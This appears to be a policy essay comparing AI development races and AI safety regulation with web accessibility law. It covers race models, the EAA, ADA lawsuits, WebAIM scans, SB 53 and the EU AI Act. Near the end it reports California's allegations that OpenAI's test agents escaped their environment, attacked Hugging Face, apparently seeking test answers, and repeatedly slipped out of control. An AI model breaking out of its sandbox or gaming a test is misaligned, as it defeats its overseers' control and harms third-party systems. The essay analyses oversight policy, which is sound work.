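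Companies can't buy full insurance cover anyway. Trout estimates that the most any one company can buy is about $20 billion, and finds that existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure. Studies of environmental damage have found that firms with little to lose take less care, and that compulsory insurance can reduce this problem.

Trout nevertheless concludes that this is not the main problem in AI. A $20 billion claim wouldn't bankrupt Alphabet or Microsoft, which have net assets in the hundreds of billions. It might have bankrupted smaller developers in 2025, but Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. Trout had earlier argued the opposite, which makes the conclusion more credible. But Trout also recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic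 risks, which would benefit Trout's own industry.

Trout chose $20 billion as the most that insurers could cover, and the result depends heavily on that choice. A $1 trillion claim would exceed the net assets of every company Trout examined. The argument about losses beyond a firm's worth is therefore weak for disasters that insurers could pay for, but much stronger for the ones AI developers say they fear most.

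Owners also lose their future profits when a company fails, which gives them another reason to be careful. Trout describes an economic model in which this can make a firm even more careful than it needs to be, if it is most likely to fail because of a ruinous accident. If it is more likely to run out of money, it takes less care than its assets alone would suggest. A young AI company that spends more than it earns probably resembles the second kind of firm. The limit on losses does not matter for the online shop, which could pay for all the harm its form does and stay in business.

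### The penalty for being second

So far we have treated the loss from a week's delay as fixed. In a race, the loss depends on what competitors do during that week. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety, *q*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *q* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

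Suppose nobody knows how able any team is, and one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *q* × *e*, so the team gains *εqe*/*μ*. But it also makes a disaster more likely if it wins, which it does with probability 1/*n*, so it loses *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

*q* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

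If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to zero for two teams and 60% for five. A higher *μ* also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more and reckless shortcuts matter less.

Armstrong and colleagues found that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two bitter rivals know their own and each other's abilities, because a leader who sees a close competitor has to cut safety to stay ahead.

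Adding competitors can raise or lower the danger, depending on how much skill matters (*μ*). If each team knows only its own ability and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72% at *μ* = 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1.3% at *μ* = 5. At the higher value, only the weakest teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

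The model simplifies a lot by assuming that each team chooses once, competes for a single prize, and cannot respond to what its rivals do. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster hits every firm equally. A real developer that comes second can still sell its AI system, and may overtake the leader a few months later.

The model also doesn't explain the neglect of accessibility. Online shops usually lose little when another shop launches a new checkout page, so *e* is close to zero, where the model predicts complete safety. Yet most home pages have accessibility faults. The model assumes that a failure ruins the winner, but a shop with an inaccessible form carries on trading. Shops can neglect accessibility without any race, so an agreement between competitors to stop racing would do little for disabled customers, although it might do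 a lot for AI safety.

A race can also make the size of a disaster largely irrelevant to whether a developer delays. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model next week, one developer's delay hardly lowers the chance of disaster. In the delay rule, Δ*p* is then close to zero, so a larger *L* makes little difference. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that competitors in such a race will deploy as if the risk weren't there, however large the catastrophe. OpenAI's clause about adjusting its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system depends on similar reasoning.

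### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race like this. It analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online and matched in pairs, who each played a company developing a technology.

In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps. An unsafe choice also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

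The winner, or both players if they tied, then risked losing everything they had earned. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which a player had chosen unsafe development. A player who had chosen it every round faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Neither of the researchers' planned predictions came true. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of players' willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data.

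The clearest finding was that players copied each other. If the opponent had just made an unsafe choice, a player's odds of making one were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. The effect of falling behind was less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen safety, each extra step behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). When a player had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to make another unsafe choice. The evidence is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

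The rules also made a small lead extremely valuable. Against an opponent who always played safe, a single unsafe choice in a nine-round game won the whole prize. Even in the group with the highest maximum risk, that choice carried only a 10% chance of losing everything. It was worth about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout, so it is unsurprising that people took it. Few markets, however, give everything to a firm that is only slightly ahead.

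Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that people would have taken less risk without one. Each player also bore the whole risk of their own choices, while most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on outsiders. The results suggest that people will accept a substantial risk to themselves to avoid coming second. But the experiment involved 338 people playing online for small sums, so it can't show whether AI executives would do the same with other people's lives.

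### Could competitors slow down anyway?

Competition doesn't always reduce safety. When customers can compare products and switch easily, firms may compete to be the safest. Trout cites economic models in which such firms spend more on safety than is worthwhile. Evidence is mixed on how competition affects harm to people who aren't customers. One study found that firms in less competitive industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it.

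A reply more specific to AI starts from the premise that competitors share the danger. In January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and examines when two firms that care only about profit would stop.

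In the model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm keeps developing as long as the percentage gain in its future profits from further progress exceeds the added risk of losing them. If another month of work would raise profits by 3% and carry a 2% risk of disaster, the firm continues. Once the risk passes 3%, it would rather stop, provided its rival does too. Neither firm goes past that point if each can immediately see the other stop and knows the other is rational.

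Both firms may race until disaster strikes if a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, or if each has too little trust that the other would ever stop. With moderate trust, slightly better monitoring can do harm at first, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information increases the danger, but the two models differ in what firms learn and when. In the older model, a team learns how able its rivals are and then makes one irreversible choice, so it learns only how close the race is. In the newer one, a firm learns what its rival is doing and can respond. A benchmark table that shows two companies level may therefore speed up a race, while inspectors who can confirm that a training run has stopped may slow it down.

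Companies may also hesitate to coordinate because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. Felstead argues that even a small chance of an investigation could deter useful cooperation on safety, and notes that Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 for guidance on what they would allow. In its charter, OpenAI makes an unusual promise: if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it.

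*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk depends on how far the leading firm's AI is ahead of that research. When the risk is high enough, the firms hold back in the only equilibrium of the kind the paper studies, even without an agreement or government involvement. At moderate risk they might race or hold back, and at low risk they race. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their best models for a while before release, because one firm can build a lead before the other notices.

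A risk that counts as "low" in this model can still be alarming. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and by 5% if they kept pace with safety research, and racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster. The two firms gain from holding back only if that risk is above 5% a year. At 4%, the chance of disaster within ten years would be about one in three, but two firms that cared only about profit would still prefer racing to a perfectly enforceable agreement to slow down.

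## Have laws and lawsuits raised the priority of accessibility, and what does that suggest for AI?

Legal requirements are the most common reason organisations give for working on accessibility, but about 96% of the most popular home pages still have accessibility faults that automated tools can detect. Laws seem to have been more effective at getting companies to start the work than to finish it.

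A law can affect a release by making a firm pay for harm it would otherwise ignore. In the checkout page example, two more weeks of work would cost the online shop $400,000 and save it only $20,000, a net loss of $380,000. The delay lowers the chance of shutting out disabled customers by 0.4, so the shop would break even on it only if it expected a $950,000 fine for shutting them out (0.4 × $950,000 = $380,000). If regulators caught only one offending shop in ten, the fine would have to be $9.5 million. A much smaller fine might persuade the shop to launch on time and repair the page soon afterwards.

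### What the laws require

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers online shopping, consumer banking, e-books, phone services and parts of passenger transport, along with products such as cash machines and e-readers. An online shop must design its checkout page to meet the Act's requirements, explain to the public how the page meets them, and keep meeting them when the page changes. If the page doesn't meet the requirements, the shop must fix it and immediately inform the national authorities.

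The requirements for services don't apply to a firm with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. A larger firm can claim an exception by arguing that a requirement would impose a "disproportionate burden". The firm assesses the burden itself, but it must keep a record, tell the authorities that it is relying on the exception, and repeat the assessment at least every five years.

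The Act requires a check before release for products but not for services. The maker of an e-reader must check that it meets the accessibility requirements and attach a CE mark before selling it. If the e-reader turns out to be inaccessible, the authorities can order it off the market, but only after giving the maker time to fix it. An online checkout page doesn't need a CE mark. National authorities check services, follow up complaints and confirm that firms have fixed problems, usually after launch.

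The Act is a directive, so each member state decides how to reach the Act's goals, as the Council of the EU explains, and each sets its own penalties. The European Union's *Chapter XI Delegated acts, implementing powers and final provisions* requires only that penalties reflect the seriousness of the fault and the number of products, services and people it affects. The same unlabelled card field could cost a shop much more in one country than in another.

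The main American law, the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, doesn't mention websites. Title II covers state and local government, and Title III covers businesses open to the public. The Department of Justice began work on web rules for both in 2010, split them into separate rulemakings in 2015 and withdrew its plans in 2017. It later finished a rule for state and local government, but businesses still have no federal technical standard.

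Private lawsuits have partly filled the gap. In 2016 Guillermo Robles, who is blind, sued Domino's because he couldn't order a pizza through its website and app with a screen reader. Domino's argued that it was unfair to hold the company to a standard the government had never issued. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that the general duty to serve disabled customers applied even though the regulator hadn't written detailed rules, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Domino's appeal.

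Disabled people and their lawyers now file thousands of lawsuits a year over inaccessible websites. Under federal law, a customer who wins can get a court order to fix the site and recover lawyers' fees, but not damages. California and some other states also allow damages. A shop that expects one modest settlement may reasonably decide to wait until somebody sues before fixing its site.

Legal requirements do draw attention to accessibility. In AbilityNet's *Digital accessibility progress since EAA* (2025), 73% of respondents named them as a motive for accessibility work, more than named inclusion or better customer experience. The figure was 72% a year earlier, so the European Accessibility Act hardly changed it. Among respondents who thought the Act affected them, 78% said their organisation had prepared for it. But the most common answer to a question about its impact, at 45%, was "nothing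 has changed".

That answer came only one to three months after the Act took effect in June, before any court had interpreted it. Some organisations may also have already made their changes by then. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the Act will achieve once authorities begin to enforce it.

### A deadline that moved

In April 2024 the Department of Justice told American state and local governments to make their websites and apps meet WCAG 2.1 at its middle level of strictness. Governments serving at least 50,000 people had until 24 April 2026, and smaller ones had another year. Four days before the first deadline, the Department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed both deadlines by a year, to April 2027 and April 2028. The earlier deadline will now fall 17 years after the Department first proposed a rule.

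The Department said it had overestimated what governments could do in two years. Schools and universities lacked money and trained staff, and generative AI couldn't yet repair inaccessible documents reliably on a large scale. One school association feared that rushing would lead to "box-checking" instead of lasting improvements.

Disability and accessibility groups objected that the dates were already a compromise after 14 years of consideration. They also said that even complex teaching software can be accessible if its makers plan for this from the start, and that a delay would penalise institutions that had done the work. The Department answered that the extension mainly helped those that had been unable to comply. That is true, but governments also learn from the extension that they may face no penalty for starting late.

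The Department expects the delay to save $2.775 billion over ten years, in present value. About $1.04 billion of this comes from paying the large start-up cost a year later. The other $1.74 billion is a year of running costs that governments won't pay because they won't yet have to do the work. The Department couldn't estimate what disabled people would lose during that year, so it left that loss out. A second postponement would also save money if estimated the same way.

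A regulator that thinks a deadline is unrealistic can often announce that it won't enforce it for a while. But as the Department pointed out, individuals could still have sued under this rule, so it had to change the rule to move the date. Their right to sue made the deadline harder to ignore quietly, but also created pressure to change it openly, much as AI developers have rewritten safety frameworks that they would otherwise have had to obey.

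Governments still have an older, general duty not to exclude disabled people. But the Department may use the extra time to propose changes to the rule. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026) treats the episode as relevant to any future rule for businesses too.

### Are websites becoming more accessible?

The longest series of measurements comes from WebAIM, which has scanned about a million popular home pages every year since its first results (WebAIM, 2019). Its software counts faults it can recognise reliably, such as a form field with no label, and elements, the pieces of code that make up a page.

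| Year | Home pages with detected WCAG failures | Errors per page | Elements per page | Errors per 100 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 97.8% | 59.6 | 782 | 7.6 |
| 2022 | 96.8% | 50.8 | 955 | 5.3 |
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 | 1,173 | 4.8 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51.0 | 1,257 | 4.1 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 | 1,437 | 3.9 |

The error counts come from the 2019 report and its successors, WebAIM (2022), WebAIM (2024), WebAIM (2025) and WebAIM (2026). *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) lists the failure rate for every year, and the 2026 element count comes from *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* (Priority Pixels, 2026).

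Ott, who sells accessibility audits and training, thinks a statistician would probably treat the latest rise in the failure rate as normal variation. But the rate rose by 1.1 percentage points, or roughly 11,000 pages, which is too large to be sampling error. With a million pages, random error in each year's figure is only about 0.02 points. Either the web got slightly worse or a different mix of sites made the list.

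The failure rate is also a harsh measure, because a page with one error counts the same as a page with a hundred. A shop could repair 55 of its 56 errors without changing the failure rate. If errors were scattered at random over today's pages, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.05 per 100 elements (ln 2 / 1,437), an eightieth of its present level, for half of the pages to have none.

Errors per element fell by nearly half between 2019 and 2026, but WebAIM warns against relying on this measure because developers can add elements that users don't notice. If a developer wraps every field on the checkout page in an extra layer of invisible code, the page may have twice as many elements but the same eight unlabelled boxes. The error rate would halve without making the page any easier for a blind customer to use.

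Form fields and images are better to count, since users do encounter them. The share of form fields with no label fell from 59% in 2019 to 34% in 2025, though part of that improvement may be because the 2025 scan accepted one more kind of label. Over the same period, the average number of fields per page rose from 3.4 to 6.3, so the number of unlabelled fields per page rose slightly, from 2.0 to 2.2. The share of images with no text description also fell, from 34% to 18.5%, but the number of such images per page fell only from about 12 to 11. Developers seem to have become more careful with each field and image, but they now put more of them on a page.

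WebAIM estimated in 2019 that software can detect only about a quarter of possible WCAG failures. WebAIM also scans only home pages, so it doesn't test whether people can complete a payment.

### Why this doesn't show that the laws failed

Nobody knows what the web would look like without accessibility laws. Between 2019 and 2026, home pages became 84% more complex while errors per page fell by 6%. Without legal pressure, errors might have increased as pages became more complex. The scan also covers the whole world. The 2025 sample included more than 60,000 pages in Russian, which averaged 85 errors each, and American lawsuits and the European Act have little influence over most of them.

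All but one of the scans took place before the European Act applied, and the American rule for state and local government still hasn't reached its first deadline. The 2025 scan will be useful mainly as a baseline. It found an average of 48 errors on German home pages (those with addresses ending in .de), 53 on French ones and 62 on Italian ones. If these numbers fall faster over the next few years than in countries outside the EU, that will be better evidence about the Act than any global average.

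Sites under more legal pressure seem to have improved more. Between 2019 and 2025, errors fell by 36% on both American government pages (from 30.5 to 19.6) and American university and college pages (from 37.1 to 23.6), compared with 14% for all pages. An earlier WebAIM report, quoted in Accesibilidad en la Web's *Resultados del estudio The WebAIM Million 2021* (2021), found that the kinds of site facing more complaints and lawsuits were among the most improved.

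Neither comparison is conclusive. WebAIM changed its source for the list of sites in 2024, and the 2025 sample had 3,325 college pages, down from 6,010 in 2019. Public bodies also differ from companies in ways unrelated to law. For example, their sites carry little advertising, and pages with advertising tend to have more errors. Shopping sites, which American plaintiffs often sue, averaged 71 errors in 2025, the most of any category. That could mean that lawsuits don't reduce errors, or that lawyers target sites that have many of them.

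### Compliance in appearance only

A company under legal pressure may look for the cheapest thing that resembles compliance. Many have bought "overlays", programs that are supposed to fix a website's accessibility automatically once the owner adds a line or two of code. accessiBe, one of the best-known sellers, advertised that its AI-powered product could make any website comply with WCAG.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, disputed this. It alleged that basic parts of customers' websites, such as menus, headings and images, still failed to meet the guidelines after the product was installed, and that accessiBe had presented paid reviews as independent opinions. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $1 million, and the Commission barred it from claiming without evidence that its automated products make websites meet the guidelines.

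An online shop that bought the overlay could have posted an accessibility statement and told its lawyers the problem was solved, while blind customers still couldn't find the field for their card number. The Commission punished the overlay's seller for false advertising, but that didn't fix the shop's form.

Sincere efforts to improve accessibility can fail. ARIA is extra code that screen readers use to identify what each part of a page is for. Its use grew nearly fivefold between 2019 and 2025, yet pages with ARIA averaged 57 errors, compared with 27 on pages without it. WebAIM cautions that ARIA may not be the cause, since the pages that use it are more complex. But 35% of the menus built with ARIA lacked needed code and so created new barriers. A manager who measured accessibility by counting ARIA labels would have overestimated progress.

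### What the AI rules require

AI law is much newer than accessibility law, and some of it mostly requires developers to keep their own promises. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about certain serious incidents. The law also protects staff who report catastrophic dangers. Google broke a promise when it published the system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late, and if SB 53 had applied then, in March 2025, the delay might also have violated the law.

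SB 53 doesn't set a level of safety or let the state block a release. A developer that finds its own framework inconvenient can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. In the invented example of an AI developer, a two-week delay cost $100 million, so such a fine would make almost no difference to a company that cared only about money.

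The EU's AI Act requires more. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act therefore requires developers to make their models safer, although it doesn't specify how much risk is too much. Developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, the voluntary document that also recommends 20 business days for outside testing. Under the Code, each company defines the level of risk it considers acceptable and promises not to go ahead with a model that exceeds it.

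In August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce these duties. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, but the Commission could stop them from selling it in Europe.

A fine for skipping a test can be far smaller than a fine for causing a disaster and still have the same effect. In the example, the two-week delay cost the developer $50 million more than it was worth to it. Because the delay lowered the chance of a disaster by only 1 in 2,000, an extra penalty after a disaster would have to be $100 billion to make up the difference, which is more than the company was worth. If the law instead required the two weeks of testing and regulators always caught companies that skipped it,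 a penalty of just over $50 million would be enough. A developer with $10 billion in annual turnover could face a European fine of up to $300 million.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies instead on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state sued on 16 November 2026 over the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) calls the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, broke its own policies and misled the public about its precautions. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary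 of the complaint, the alleged failures include not carrying out the continuous monitoring called for in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major developer has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Other companies' models have broken into real systems during tests, so the problem is clearly not unique to OpenAI, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate. No court has ruled on any of the allegations yet.

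The suit combines a deception claim with a nuisance claim. If OpenAI promised the public strict monitoring and didn't provide it, the state can argue that OpenAI deceived people, much as the Federal Trade Commission argued about accessiBe. A company could avoid a deception claim by promising less. The nuisance claim is about the danger itself, so it could succeed whatever OpenAI had promised, but a judge would have to decide what safeguards were necessary without a standard as specific as WCAG.

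In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the penalties may matter less than any court orders. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests. If each incident counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties for 80 would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted violations by the number of misled customers. The court could also order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which might delay later releases.

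| Rule or case | Disclosure | Following the firm's own policy | An actual level of safety or accessibility | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Accessibility Act | Yes | No | Yes, in some detail | Authorities can withdraw products that firms fail to correct |
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| EU AI Act | Yes, largely to regulators | Not in itself | Yes, in general terms | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
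| EU Code of Practice | Yes, largely to regulators | Yes | Each company sets its own | Companies promise to hold back models they judge too risky |
| California's suit | Alleges misleading statements | Alleges breaches | Seeks adequate safeguards | A court order could limit testing |

California also has a 2025 agreement with OpenAI, made when the state allowed the company to restructure. The agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI has given that committee the authority to delay a release. This is the closest California comes to legally requiring a safety review that can delay a release, but it applies only to OpenAI, and the company's own directors conduct the review.

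### Which remedies carry over?

Letting more than one party enforce the law looks worth copying. Because individuals could sue, the Department of Justice couldn't quietly ignore its own deadline. By contrast, if California's Attorney General decides not to enforce SB 53, nobody else can seek its penalties. Private suits would be harder to design for AI, because members of the public can't tell when a developer has skipped a test, whereas a blind customer knows at once when they can't use a form. A narrower right to sue, perhaps for employees or outside testers, might work better than a general one. It would also need safeguards against weak claims brought only for a settlement.

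Governments can require accessibility in the products they buy without proving that anyone has suffered harm. Since 2001, US federal agencies have had to buy technology that disabled people can use, with some exceptions, and suppliers usually complete a standard form describing how far a product conforms. The European Act's requirements also apply to public purchasing. A supplier whose product falls short may lose a contract, which is a more immediate threat than a lawsuit. This may be one reason accessibility professionals reported some of the strongest commitment at firms that sell to other businesses.

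A government could similarly refuse to buy an AI model unless outsiders had tested it for long enough. Unlike most business customers, it has reason to care about harm to the public. The suppliers' accessibility forms are a reason for caution, though, because companies fill them in themselves. Purchasing rules would also have little effect on a developer that earned nearly all its money from other customers, and they couldn't stop it from releasing a model to everyone else.

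Measurable standards carry over to AI only in part, because AI tests go out of date much faster than accessibility standards. WCAG 2.1 dates from 2018 and can still be used to identify an unlabelled form field, although the Department of Justice complained that the explanatory web pages linked to it can change without notice, leaving governments unsure what they must do. By contrast, a list of dangerous prompts from 2024 would not have shown whether hundreds of agents could break out of a test environment in 2026.

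Lawmakers could set the testing procedure instead of the questions, specifying how long outside testers must have with the model, who chooses the tests, who sees the results and who can delay the release. An inspector can check how many days testers had without knowing what the next model will be able to do. A developer could still comply in appearance only, by giving testers four weeks with an early version or a model that refuses their questions, so the rule would also have to specify the kind of access.

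AI law should not copy accessibility law's practice of waiting for complaints. Waiting works tolerably well for a checkout page, because the shop can still fix the page after someone complains. The attack on Hugging Face happened in July, and California announced its investigation in September and sued in November. In the meantime, OpenAI had released a new flagship model. If the agents had attacked a hospital's systems instead of looking for the answers to a test, a court order four months later would have come too late to protect the patients.

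Reports of minor incidents could serve as early complaints if they reached regulators. California says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators. SB 53 might not have required it to report the rest. Under the law, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If an agent broke into a website without hurting anyone, the incident could fail to meet either condition.
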